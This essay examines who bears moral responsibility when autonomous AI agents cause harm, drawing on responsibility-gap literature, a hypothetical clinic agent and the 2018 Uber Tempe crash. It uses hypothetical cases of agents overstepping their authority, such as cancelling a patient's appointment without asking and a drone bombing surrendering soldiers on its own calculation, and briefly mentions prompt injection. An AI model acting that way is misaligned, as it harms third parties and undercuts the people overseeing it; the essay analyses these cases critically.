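# Who is morally responsible when an autonomous AI agent does harm: users, tool-makers and third parties

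## Who the parties are and what responsibility requires

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. Earlier AI could find the best train from Paris to London, while an agent can also buy the ticket, to use an example from Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle office work. An agent's actions can do harm, and because several people and organisations shape what it does, they may disagree about which of them is responsible. Philosophers faced the same problem earlier with medical machines, military drones and self-driving cars, and they draw on a much older literature about when someone deserves blame.

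### The parties to an ordinary task

Consider a small clinic whose doctor will be away on Friday. The manager tells an agent to move that day's appointments to the following week. The agent opens the booking system, reads the entries, looks for free slots and writes to the patients. The clinic is imaginary, but wrong medical appointments are among the examples of harm in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that use agents. Several parties have a part in what happens to the patients:

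- The user sets the task and grants access. Here the user is the clinic, acting through its manager, who worded the request and let the agent change the diary as well as read it.
- The tool-maker builds the product through which the model acts. That includes the scaffold, the ordinary software that connects a model to files, commands and the internet. The tool-maker decides whether the agent has to stop and ask before it cancels anything.
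- The model-maker trains the underlying AI model, and so influences how often the agent guesses when it ought to ask.
- The host runs a system that the agent touches, in this case the booking software. It decides what a logged-in program may do and whether anyone can restore a deleted entry.
- The patient is a third party who chose none of this and may not know that an agent was involved.
- Other third parties can contribute to the harm, for instance by sending the clinic a message with instructions for the agent hidden in it.

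Policy documents describe much the same chain under other names. IMDA lists model developers, system and tooling providers, the deploying organisation and its end users. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later version that also separates companies supplying a platform from those building applications on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds the "recipient", the person who experiences the action but had no part in producing it.

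Agreeing on who the parties are does not settle what each is responsible for. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the main duty on the program that coordinates the model and tools, which in practice means on the program's maker. It says the program should reject false results from other software, protect the user from harm and resolve any problems involving third parties. The user keeps the final responsibility for having used the chain of software at all. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* opposes making one party responsible for everything, because nobody controls the whole chain and that party would be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The two positions are probably closer than they look, since a manager can be responsible for a careless request without being responsible for everything the software did with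 it.

Older computer accidents had the same structure, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability all played a part, and any one of them alone might not have killed anyone.

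### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the following week is nearly full. The agent cancels one appointment outright instead of asking the manager what to do. The patient, who has an infected wound, misses treatment and ends up in hospital. The tool-maker had promised its customers that the agent would always ask before cancelling. A week earlier, without telling customers, it had removed that step because it slowed the product down.

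Causal responsibility means only having been a cause. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The manager's request, the missing approval step, the model's training, the doctor's trip and the agent's own action all meet this test. It rules out very few people, so causation alone cannot show who is at fault, although Porter and colleagues treat it as necessary for both legal liability and moral responsibility.

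Blameworthiness means deserving blame, usually because one could have known of the harm and prevented it. On these facts, the tool-maker is blameworthy. The manager relied on a promise and had no reason to doubt it.

Answerability means owing others an explanation and a response, whether or not one is to blame. The clinic took on the patient's care, so it has to explain what happened, see the patient quickly and presumably apologise. "The software did it" would not be enough. Philosophers use the word in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, David Shoemaker ties answerability to a person's judgments about what is worth doing. Porter and colleagues do not use the term, but they think it reasonable to ask people for their reasons only if those people acted voluntarily and could have foreseen the result. In the broader sense used here,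 the clinic is answerable because of its role, even if the manager could have foreseen nothing.

Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or accept punishment. It often, but not always, follows fault. Under strict product liability, a maker can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was not careless, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. If a legislature extended such a rule to users of agents, the clinic would have to pay even though it did nothing wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that no legal regime yet apportions responsibility among all the parties in such a chain.

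Most philosophers would accept that the agent caused the harm but would not hold it morally responsible. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives a different reason: blame is pointless if its target cannot feel it or be affected by it in some other way.

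### Control, knowledge and foreseeability

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame. Under the control condition, the person must have acted freely and been able to influence the outcome. Under the knowledge, or epistemic, condition, they must have been aware of what they were doing and what might come of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a wall button in a gym and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. Mary falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse weakens if he works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread, or if he missed a clear warning sign above the button. Most philosophers accept that ignorance does not fully excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant.

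Someone can still satisfy the control condition when an agent is running on its own. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway and hits a cyclist during a seizure. The driver had no control over the steering wheel at that moment, but did control the earlier decision to drive despite the known risk. A clinic that starts an agent, or a company that releases one, makes the same kind of decision.

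The driver did not know when or where the accident would happen, or whether it would happen at all. So the knowledge condition cannot require predicting the particular event. Most versions require that the consequence was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in that position could have expected it, whether or not the actual person did. This standard is disputed in two ways, and both matter for AI agents.

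One disagreement is about how specific the expectation has to be. Some philosophers require a belief that exactly this kind of event might follow, such as a broken arm in Mary's case. Others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. Under the strict view, the tool-maker could plead that it never imagined an untreated wound. That seems too generous to a company that removes a safeguard from software it sells to clinics, because it can know that missing an appointment might harm a patient without knowing the diagnosis.

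The other dispute is about people who never considered the risk. Philosophers known as volitionists argue that John's ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that he knew at the time was wrong, such as discarding the booklet. If he was ignorant then too, we have to look for a still earlier act, and we may never find one he knew was wrong. On this argument, careless people deserve blame far less often than we suppose, and a tool-maker might escape blame because it never thought about cancellations. Critics reply that people should not be able to avoid blame in this way. Their reply is stronger when someone's role includes finding out about such risks, as it does for a company selling a product that acts without supervision.

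What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* recounts the case of a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it because it spread much faster than expected. Worms were then so new that philosophers could seriously ask whether the programmer had been negligent. Nobody would now accept the excuse that the rapid spread was unforeseeable. Similarly, an agent's maker may have a fair excuse the first time the agent does something unheard-of, but a much weaker one the second time.

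### How the same start can end differently

It is harder to foresee what an agent will do than what a button will do, partly because of how agents pick their actions. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action based on what it has seen so far. If *s* is everything the agent has seen (the manager's request, the diary entries and the results of earlier commands) and *a* is a possible next action, a non-deterministic policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each *a* given *s*. The software then draws one action according to those probabilities.

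Say the agent has found no free slot for the patient and has only two options:

π(ask the manager | *s*) = 0.99

π(cancel the appointment | *s*) = 0.01

The agent asks the manager a question ninety-nine times in a hundred. If a long job contained fifty independent choices with these odds, the chance of at least one cancellation would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real choices are not independent, because each action changes what the agent sees next, which changes *s* and all the later probabilities.

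A language model in fact makes a random draw for each token, a word or piece of a word, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on results by collecting 60,000 runs of agents repairing faults in real software. They ran each combination of model, scaffold and settings ten times on the same 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% every time.

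In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". As a result, the first looked in a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second looked through a whole directory and completed the task. Both ran at temperature 0, a setting at which the software should always choose the most likely token. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests still produce small differences, so a tool-maker cannot remove the variation just by using this setting.

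Agents' results on office work also vary from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. This variation may be concentrated in certain tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) fixed the clock and every outside source of chance, and found that eight tasks accounted for most of the remaining differences between runs, while 25 others came out nearly the same every time. If this holds more widely, a maker who repeats its tests can learn which tasks an agent performs inconsistently, which makes "it was random" a weaker excuse.

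Besides chance in the draw, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions, faulty tools and delays in outside systems as sources of variation. The surroundings can also change between runs, as when another receptionist fills the last free slot a second before the agent looks. Outsiders can plant instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. In each of these cases *s* changes but the policy does not. A model-maker can also replace the model after the clinic has bought the tool, which changes π even though nobody at the clinic has touched anything. *ContractBench* fixed the exact model version in its experiments. A tool-maker who does not do this, or who accepts a new version without repeating the tests, no longer knows how the product it is selling behaves.

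These sources matter morally because different people control them. The clinic can write a clearer request, the tool-maker can require approval for cancellations, and the model-maker can give notice before replacing a model. Whoever planted an instruction did so on purpose and is to blame in a way the others are not, though a tool-maker who left the agent open to such tricks may share some of the blame.

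### What randomness changes

Even when an agent behaves randomly, its maker can know how often an outcome will occur without being able to predict a single case. Suppose the tool-maker found the 1% figure in its own tests, and 10,000 clinics each reach the full-week situation once. The tool-maker should expect about a hundred cancelled appointments, though it cannot say which patients will lose theirs. The manager, who runs the task once, faces only a 1% chance of a cancellation, but the tool-maker can be almost certain that some will happen. It therefore has to justify releasing a product that cancels appointments at that rate, without an approval step and perhaps without telling the clinics. Not knowing which patients would be affected does not excuse the release. This assumes that the tests included the full-week situation, and IMDA concedes that makers cannot test every outcome before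 release.

None of that is unique to AI. A brake manufacturer may know that one unit in 100,000 will fail without knowing which car carries it, and we do not usually find this puzzling. But a brake can fail in only a few ways, which engineers can list, while an agent that operates a computer can, as IMDA points out, do anything a person could do with that computer and a browser. An agent asked to move appointments might email a patient's records to the wrong address or delete the diary, and each step could be a normal use of a working tool.

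*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* maintains that the kinds of accident are still limited. A user of a self-driving car knows that it may hit a cyclist, even if no one can say when. This is convincing for cars, but for an agent with free use of a computer, it depends on how general a description of the harm one accepts. IMDA uses five headings, including data breaches and disruption to connected systems, and almost every harm is foreseeable when described that broadly. If blame requires foreseeing something more specific, there will be some harms that no one could have expected. Those harms are the most likely to create a responsibility gap, in which it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions.

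The user and the tool-maker partly determine how wide the range is. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what it has permission to do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself when and how to act). A clinic that gives the agent access only to the diary can foresee most of what might go wrong. If it hands over a logged-in computer instead, it has to consider what the agent might do with the email account, the payment system and every file on the disk.

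## The argument that no one is responsible, and the replies

The idea of a responsibility gap is older than today's agents. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with a Mars rover that a technician steers by radio from Earth. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and during a sandstorm the rover falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, who had very little control, and society absorbs the loss. Matthias then imagines a rover that steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, rates how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks difficult. When this rover falls into a hole, no human has given the command that put it there, and the programmer can reply that the program was sound and that the rover was acting on experience it had gathered on Mars.

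### Why some harms seem to be nobody's responsibility

Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice.
2. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the operator through the instruction manual. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as described, and the maker answers for defects.
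3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, so its maker cannot predict or check everything it will do.
4. Operators often cannot supervise such a machine either, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
5. Some of the harm it does is therefore outside anyone's control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for that harm.
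6. People will go on using these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. The gap will therefore grow unless morality and law change.

The claim about learning applies better to the lifts Matthias describes than to most current agents. Those lifts adjust to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of how they work. One lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a costly meeting. By then the lift no longer behaves as it did when it left the factory. In most current agents, by contrast, the underlying model stays fixed while the agent works, so a maker can run the same version thousands of times before selling it and count the failures.

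Matthias would not be persuaded by the count. In a footnote, he dismisses statistics as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. He seems to dismiss them too quickly, because the maker had to decide whether to sell the lift at all, and the failure rate is directly relevant to that decision.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls it the classic statement of the problem. Sparrow imagines a pilotless aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft correctly identifies its target and bombs it anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow considers each candidate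 to stand trial in the pilot's place.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the buyers accepted that risk. Sparrow thinks it matters more that an autonomous system can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

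The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An officer who fires artillery knows that some shells will miss their targets and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be punished for a decision the officer did not make. We can't punish the machine either, because punishment has to make its object suffer in a way that would leave us feeling we had done a serious wrong if the machine turned out to be innocent.

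Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too young to be fully responsible. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use them, because respect for an enemy requires that someone can be held responsible for each killing, and with these weapons it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

This conclusion does not carry over easily to an agent that books appointments. Sparrow allows that the artillery comparison may be close enough if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is unpredictable. An agent that cancels an appointment in one run out of a hundred looks much more like a stray shell than like a pilot with its own reasons for killing prisoners. Civilian life also has no rule that someone must be responsible for every accident. We do not look for someone to blame when lightning burns down a barn, though we may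 want the farmer to have insurance.

Responsibility can also disappear when several people had plenty of control. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits them for machine learning. All four could arise at the clinic whose agent cancelled an appointment. So many people contributed that each can blame another ("many hands"). The tool-maker can say that all software has faults ("bugs"), and the receptionist can tell the patient that the computer did it ("computer as scapegoat"). The tool-maker also owns the product and profits from it, while its click-through terms disclaim liability for damage ("ownership without liability").

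Matthias and Sparrow argue that there may be no fair grounds for holding anyone responsible. Nissenbaum argues that such grounds often exist but institutions let people avoid responsibility. She therefore proposed practical remedies, including a clear standard of care for programmers and strict liability for defective consumer software. If she is right, proper investigation would close some apparent responsibility gaps.

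### Handing over control is a choice

Matthias infers that no one is responsible for what a machine does from the fact that no one controls it while it runs. The case of the driver with epilepsy shows that this does not follow, since people can be to blame for an earlier decision. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, make the same point about a drunk driver and extend it to people who are nowhere near the accident. Someone who sabotages a car can be to blame for the crash that follows. Likewise, if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are to blame, even though none of them was driving. By the same reasoning, a company that gives a machine an unethical task in order to avoid blame is to blame for doing so.

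*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) considers harder cases, in which nobody was negligent. In one, Jacinta is riding in a self-driving car when a small child runs into the road. Trees cast striped shadows there, so the sensors are slow to detect the child. The car signals Jacinta to take over but gives her too little time to do so, and it injures the child.

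Porter replies that using such a system is a form of delegating. An autonomous system is more like a hired cook than like good kitchen equipment, because it takes over the decisions as well as the labour. Jacinta delegates by starting the journey, regulators by approving the car for that kind of road, and engineers by setting the limits within which it operates. Porter calls them all principals, and holds that the consequences are as attributable to each of them as if they had acted personally.

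Starting something would not be enough to make a person responsible for the harm that results. A person who arranges a cricket match, for example, is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. According to Porter, delegation is different because the delegate acts in the principal's place and with the principal's authority.

Whether the principals also deserve blame is a separate question. Porter thinks they do if they were negligent, or if the purpose of delegating did not morally justify the risk to others. This test is demanding, but evidence can help apply it. The clinic's tool-maker would have to argue that the time it saved by removing the approval step was worth some missed treatment and that the clinics did not need to know, and both claims are hard to defend.

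The phrase "as if they had acted personally" is harder to accept. When a manager delegates to a human assistant, the assistant keeps some of the responsibility, because they agreed to the job and could have refused an improper order. If the assistant cancelled appointments out of spite, we would not treat the manager as having cancelled them. Porter grants that machines neither consent nor act intentionally, but replies that delegation requires only that someone hand over decision-making. That may be a fair account of delegation, but it does not show that the principal is responsible for everything the delegate does.

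The more modest claim that people are responsible for deciding to delegate, and for the risks they create by doing so, is enough to answer Matthias. He comes close to conceding it in another footnote, where he writes that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it is often the central issue when agents do harm. The claim does not settle cases in which everyone took care, the risk was worth taking and somebody was hurt anyway.

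### Responsibility without blame

Nobody deserves blame in those cases, but one can accept this and still hold that someone has to respond to the harm. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gives the example of a child at a family dinner who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it and may not have been able to prevent it, but we still expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

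Goetze calls the parents "morally entangled" with the child, meaning it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's behaviour begins. The makers of an autonomous system are entangled with it in the same way, because they chose its training data and goals and judged when it was ready. When it does harm, they should take responsibility, which may mean apologising, offering compensation, explaining what happened and changing the system. Goetze prefers this to strict liability or a professional code because those impose new rules from above, while people already recognise such duties towards their children and pets.

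Goetze holds that the duty is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity, so a parent owes more than a citizen whose country has done wrong. But a programmer who cares only about the salary would then seem to owe victims less than a dedicated colleague who did the same work. The person's role and power to put things right seem better measures, and Goetze appeals to these elsewhere, observing that computing professionals are in the best position to anticipate and correct harm.

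Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), reaches a similar result by defining strict answerability. A person is strictly answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. The model case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who is taking every care runs over a child. The driver would wrong the parents a second time if he told them that it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and the assurance that he took care, even if they already know the facts.

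David Shoemaker disagrees. He ties answerability to a person's judgments, and says this driver is not answerable because hitting the child reflected none of the driver's judgments. The disagreement may be partly verbal, since both sides could accept that the driver should speak to the parents but differ over whether to call the reason "responsibility".

Applied to AI, Kiener's definition makes many people responsible. Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the two problems combine and the car skids. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Kiener holds that both people are answerable for all of it. Each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved, but a person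 must actually contribute to the harm to be responsible. If Carol had built only a backup system that would have caused the same crash if Dan's settings had not caused it first, Dan alone would be answerable.

Engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and executives may all be responsible too. Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance". It creates a dilemma because victims cannot in practice demand answers from everyone, but picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. The second claim is probably overstated. Kiener accepts that people who contributed more can have a stronger duty to answer, and that it can be appropriate to approach them first. A patient who starts with the clinic, and has it press the tool-maker for an explanation, has not chosen anyone arbitrarily.

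Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, dropped the requirement of a prior obligation. His 2016 account of distributed moral responsibility deals with harms that result from many morally neutral acts by people and programs in a network. By default, everyone whose act was causally relevant is fully responsible, whatever they intended, though the default can be overridden in a particular case. Floridi took the idea of responsibility without fault from strict liability. He also compared his scheme to back-propagation, which trains a neural network by passing its error backwards so that every connection adjusts. If everyone knows that they will be held responsible in this way, everyone has a reason to take care and to watch what the others are doing.

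Floridi's rule may work well as an incentive, but as an account of who is responsible, it faces the objection that it ignores what people could have known. For example, the patient who took the last free slot in the clinic's diary was causally relevant, because otherwise the agent could have moved the appointment there. The rule therefore makes that patient fully responsible by default. A defender can say that this is an obvious case for an override, but the reason for the override is that the patient could not have known, so the rule ends up relying on a knowledge condition after all.

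The default also determines who has to prove their innocence. A large company has the transcripts of the run and lawyers to interpret them, but a volunteer whose free program contributed to the harm may have neither. Kiener's obligation requirement avoids some of this unfairness, since a person who booked a slot had no duty to guard against missed treatment.

### Whether a gap can exist, and whether it would be bad

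Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the search for responsibility gaps is misguided because the idea of a gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to assign it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. Fitting blame can therefore always be assigned.

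The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on how "gap" is defined. Matthias says that blaming anyone when a learning machine goes wrong would be unjust, and that this leaves us with a problem. He never says that blame is fitting in such cases. Kiener describes a gap as an absence of responsibility combined with a need for it, which is not contradictory, because we can need something that is absent.

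Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why a gap seems to exist. We picture a human doing what the machine did, notice that the human would deserve blame, and conclude that someone must deserve the same amount of blame. Sparrow, for example, compares the machine to a human war criminal. If a machine is not a moral agent, a young child is the better comparison, and when a toddler breaks a vase, we do not assume that someone else must deserve the blame an adult would have deserved.

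They propose looking instead for a control gap, which exists when an agent has less control than the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, this means that the agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes does not, even if she also kills someone. They argue that those who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to close such gaps, for instance through safety engineering or meaningful human control, and that we may reasonably demand lower risks from machines than from people.

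This moves the question of responsibility to before the harm. If cancelling one appointment in a hundred without asking is too risky, the clinic's agent had a control gap when it was released, and its maker was failing in a duty before any patient was harmed. One drawback is that somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable. Another is that the account offers less to a patient hurt by a system that met the standard.

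Another reply is that gaps exist and are sometimes good. Kiener remarks that few writers explain why a gap would be a serious problem, and Peter Königs's *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* is optimistic about the whole issue. John Danaher goes furthest, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Some choices are tragic in the sense that every option wrongs somebody. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients who will die without it. A doctor who chooses between them may carry the guilt for years. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that the answer was obvious, by passing the decision to someone else or by accepting the burden. Danaher suggests that a machine could make some of these decisions so that nobody has to suffer for making them.

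This has some appeal, but someone would still have to choose the rule by which the machine ranks patients, and that person would bear the burden, though less vividly. The dead patient's family would also lose something. Sparrow argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons, which seems as true in a hospital as in a war. The argument also covers only tragic choices. When an agent cancels an appointment that it could have asked about, it had a good option, so a responsibility gap would spare nobody a terrible decision.

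### The agent as a candidate

One way to fill the gap is to hold the agent itself responsible. According to Goetze, Hellström suggests in *On the moral responsibility of military robots* (2012) that people already tend to see sufficiently autonomous robots as responsible, and that robots trained by reward and penalty respond to something like praise and blame. Goetze replies that such training is closer to retraining a dangerous dog. It manages behaviour, whereas blame is addressed to a member of the moral community who can understand why the act was wrong.

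That part of Goetze's case is weaker than it was in 2022. Current language models respond to moral considerations in what they read, and sometimes decline a task and give a moral objection to it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a moral agent as one that can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Current models at least imitate this, though whether they do more is disputed. Porter argues that nothing rules out machine responsibility in principle, and that a future system that learned to act for the sake of others might bear a small share of responsibility alongside its human principals.

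Better reasoning in AI agents does not answer Sparrow's objection about suffering. An operator can delete, restrict or retrain an agent, but there is no agreed evidence that any of this is bad for the agent in a way that would make it a punishment. Such evidence would matter for more than blame. Sparrow points out that a machine capable of being punished would also have moral claims on us, so an army that built such machines to spare its soldiers would have to worry about the machines too.

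There is also a practical reason to be cautious about blaming the agent. It has no money of its own and cannot change how its maker tests the next version. It may be able to restore a file or write an apology, but its user can have it do those things without settling whether it is a moral agent. The maker loses nothing if people blame the agent, which is why Nissenbaum counted the computer as a scapegoat. If Kiener is right that responsibility does not shrink when more people share it, even an agent that was responsible would not excuse anyone else.

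### Two users and one unlucky run

Ruth and Owen are bookkeepers who use the same agent to send tax statements to their clients. The maker's published figures show that about one run in a thousand sends a statement to the wrong person, which is less often than either of them made that mistake by hand. Both give the agent access to a single folder, test it on dummy addresses and check a sample of the messages. Ruth's run goes well. Owen does nothing differently, but his run sends one client's bank details to a stranger, and the client spends £400 dealing with the consequences.

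Philosophers call it moral luck when our judgment of people depends on something they could not control. If people should be blamed only for what they control, neither Ruth nor Owen deserves any blame. Yet it would be strange for Owen to feel no worse than Ruth. Like the lorry driver, he has things to do that she does not, starting with calling the client. A natural way to reconcile these reactions is to say that luck changed what Owen owes but not how well he behaved. If both had skipped the checks, they would have been equally careless, but only Owen would be to blame for a harm.

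None of the works discussed here considers this pair, but their principles can be applied to Owen's run:

| Position | Blame | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | None, if neither Owen nor the maker had enough control over the run | Society can spread the cost, for example through insurance |
| Sparrow | Owen answers for the risk he accepted, like the artillery officer, unless the agent truly chose its own ends | Not the subject of the argument, which is about whether to deploy weapons |
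| Nissenbaum | Depends on whether anyone fell below a proper standard of care | The maker pays if the software was defective, with no need to prove fault |
| Porter | None, if the purpose justified the risk | The harm is attributable to Owen and the maker, which is a reason to look to them |
| Goetze | None | The maker should apologise, explain, help the client and improve the agent; Owen has similar duties as the person who used it |
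| Kiener | None, unless the inquiry finds a fault | Owen and the maker both owe the client an answer; money is a separate question |
| Floridi | Full responsibility for all who contributed, by default and without fault | Everyone in the network has reason to correct their part |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | None if the risk was acceptable; otherwise the maker, and perhaps Owen | Whoever can reduce an unacceptable risk must do so |
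| Danaher | No special reason to welcome a gap, since the choice was not tragic | Not the subject of the argument |

Most of them would not blame Owen, but they disagree more about what should happen next. Matthias's mention of insurance suggests one way to stop luck from deciding who pays. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a £400 loss, the expected cost is 40p a run, and a fund that collected this amount from Ruth, Owen and every other user would cover the average loss. Ruth would then pay as much as Owen. Owen would still have to telephone the client himself, though, because he owes her an explanation as the person she trusted with her bank details.

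Owen can truthfully say that he was unlucky. The maker cannot, because across all its customers some misdirected statements were almost certain.

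## Two car crashes: dividing fault between driver and maker

In two American car crashes, the person behind the wheel could have braked, whereas Owen could not have stopped his agent's message once it was on its way to a stranger. After each crash, the authorities had to decide how to divide the blame between the driver and the company that built the system.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data and video. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*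 (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
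| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The software detected an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors therefore detected Herzberg early enough. The software failed to predict her path, largely because of two design choices. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object that had not yet moved. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

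The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over. The software did not warn the driver when the delay began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the car would only slow gently, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

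Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies regarded the systems as incompatible, because the two radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran that test on its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real system may have missed her less often. But Uber had removed a safeguard without fully replacing it, which left the driver as the main protection in an emergency.

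Vasquez was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. A television show was streaming on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console, and she had looked towards that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. Herzberg was in clear view for at least 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

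Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Until the autumn of 2017 it had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. According to Fortune (2019), it then cut the crew to one so it could run more cars, while other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. A camera filmed each driver, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. Arizona let companies test on its roads without first reviewing their plans for managing the risks. Herzberg was crossing unlawfully and had taken drugs that may have affected her judgment.

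The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed the failings of Uber and Arizona, along with Herzberg's crossing, as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages. Still, ranking Vasquez's inattention above the other causes needs a justification, since the death seems to have depended on Uber's design choices as much as on her glance at the console.

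### The driver as a moral crumple zone

A grand jury indicted the driver, Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber and its officials faced no charges, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family (Streetsblog SF, 2019).

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human closest to an automated system can play a similar role. When the system fails, that person takes the blame despite having little control over it, and the reputations of the system and its makers stay largely intact.

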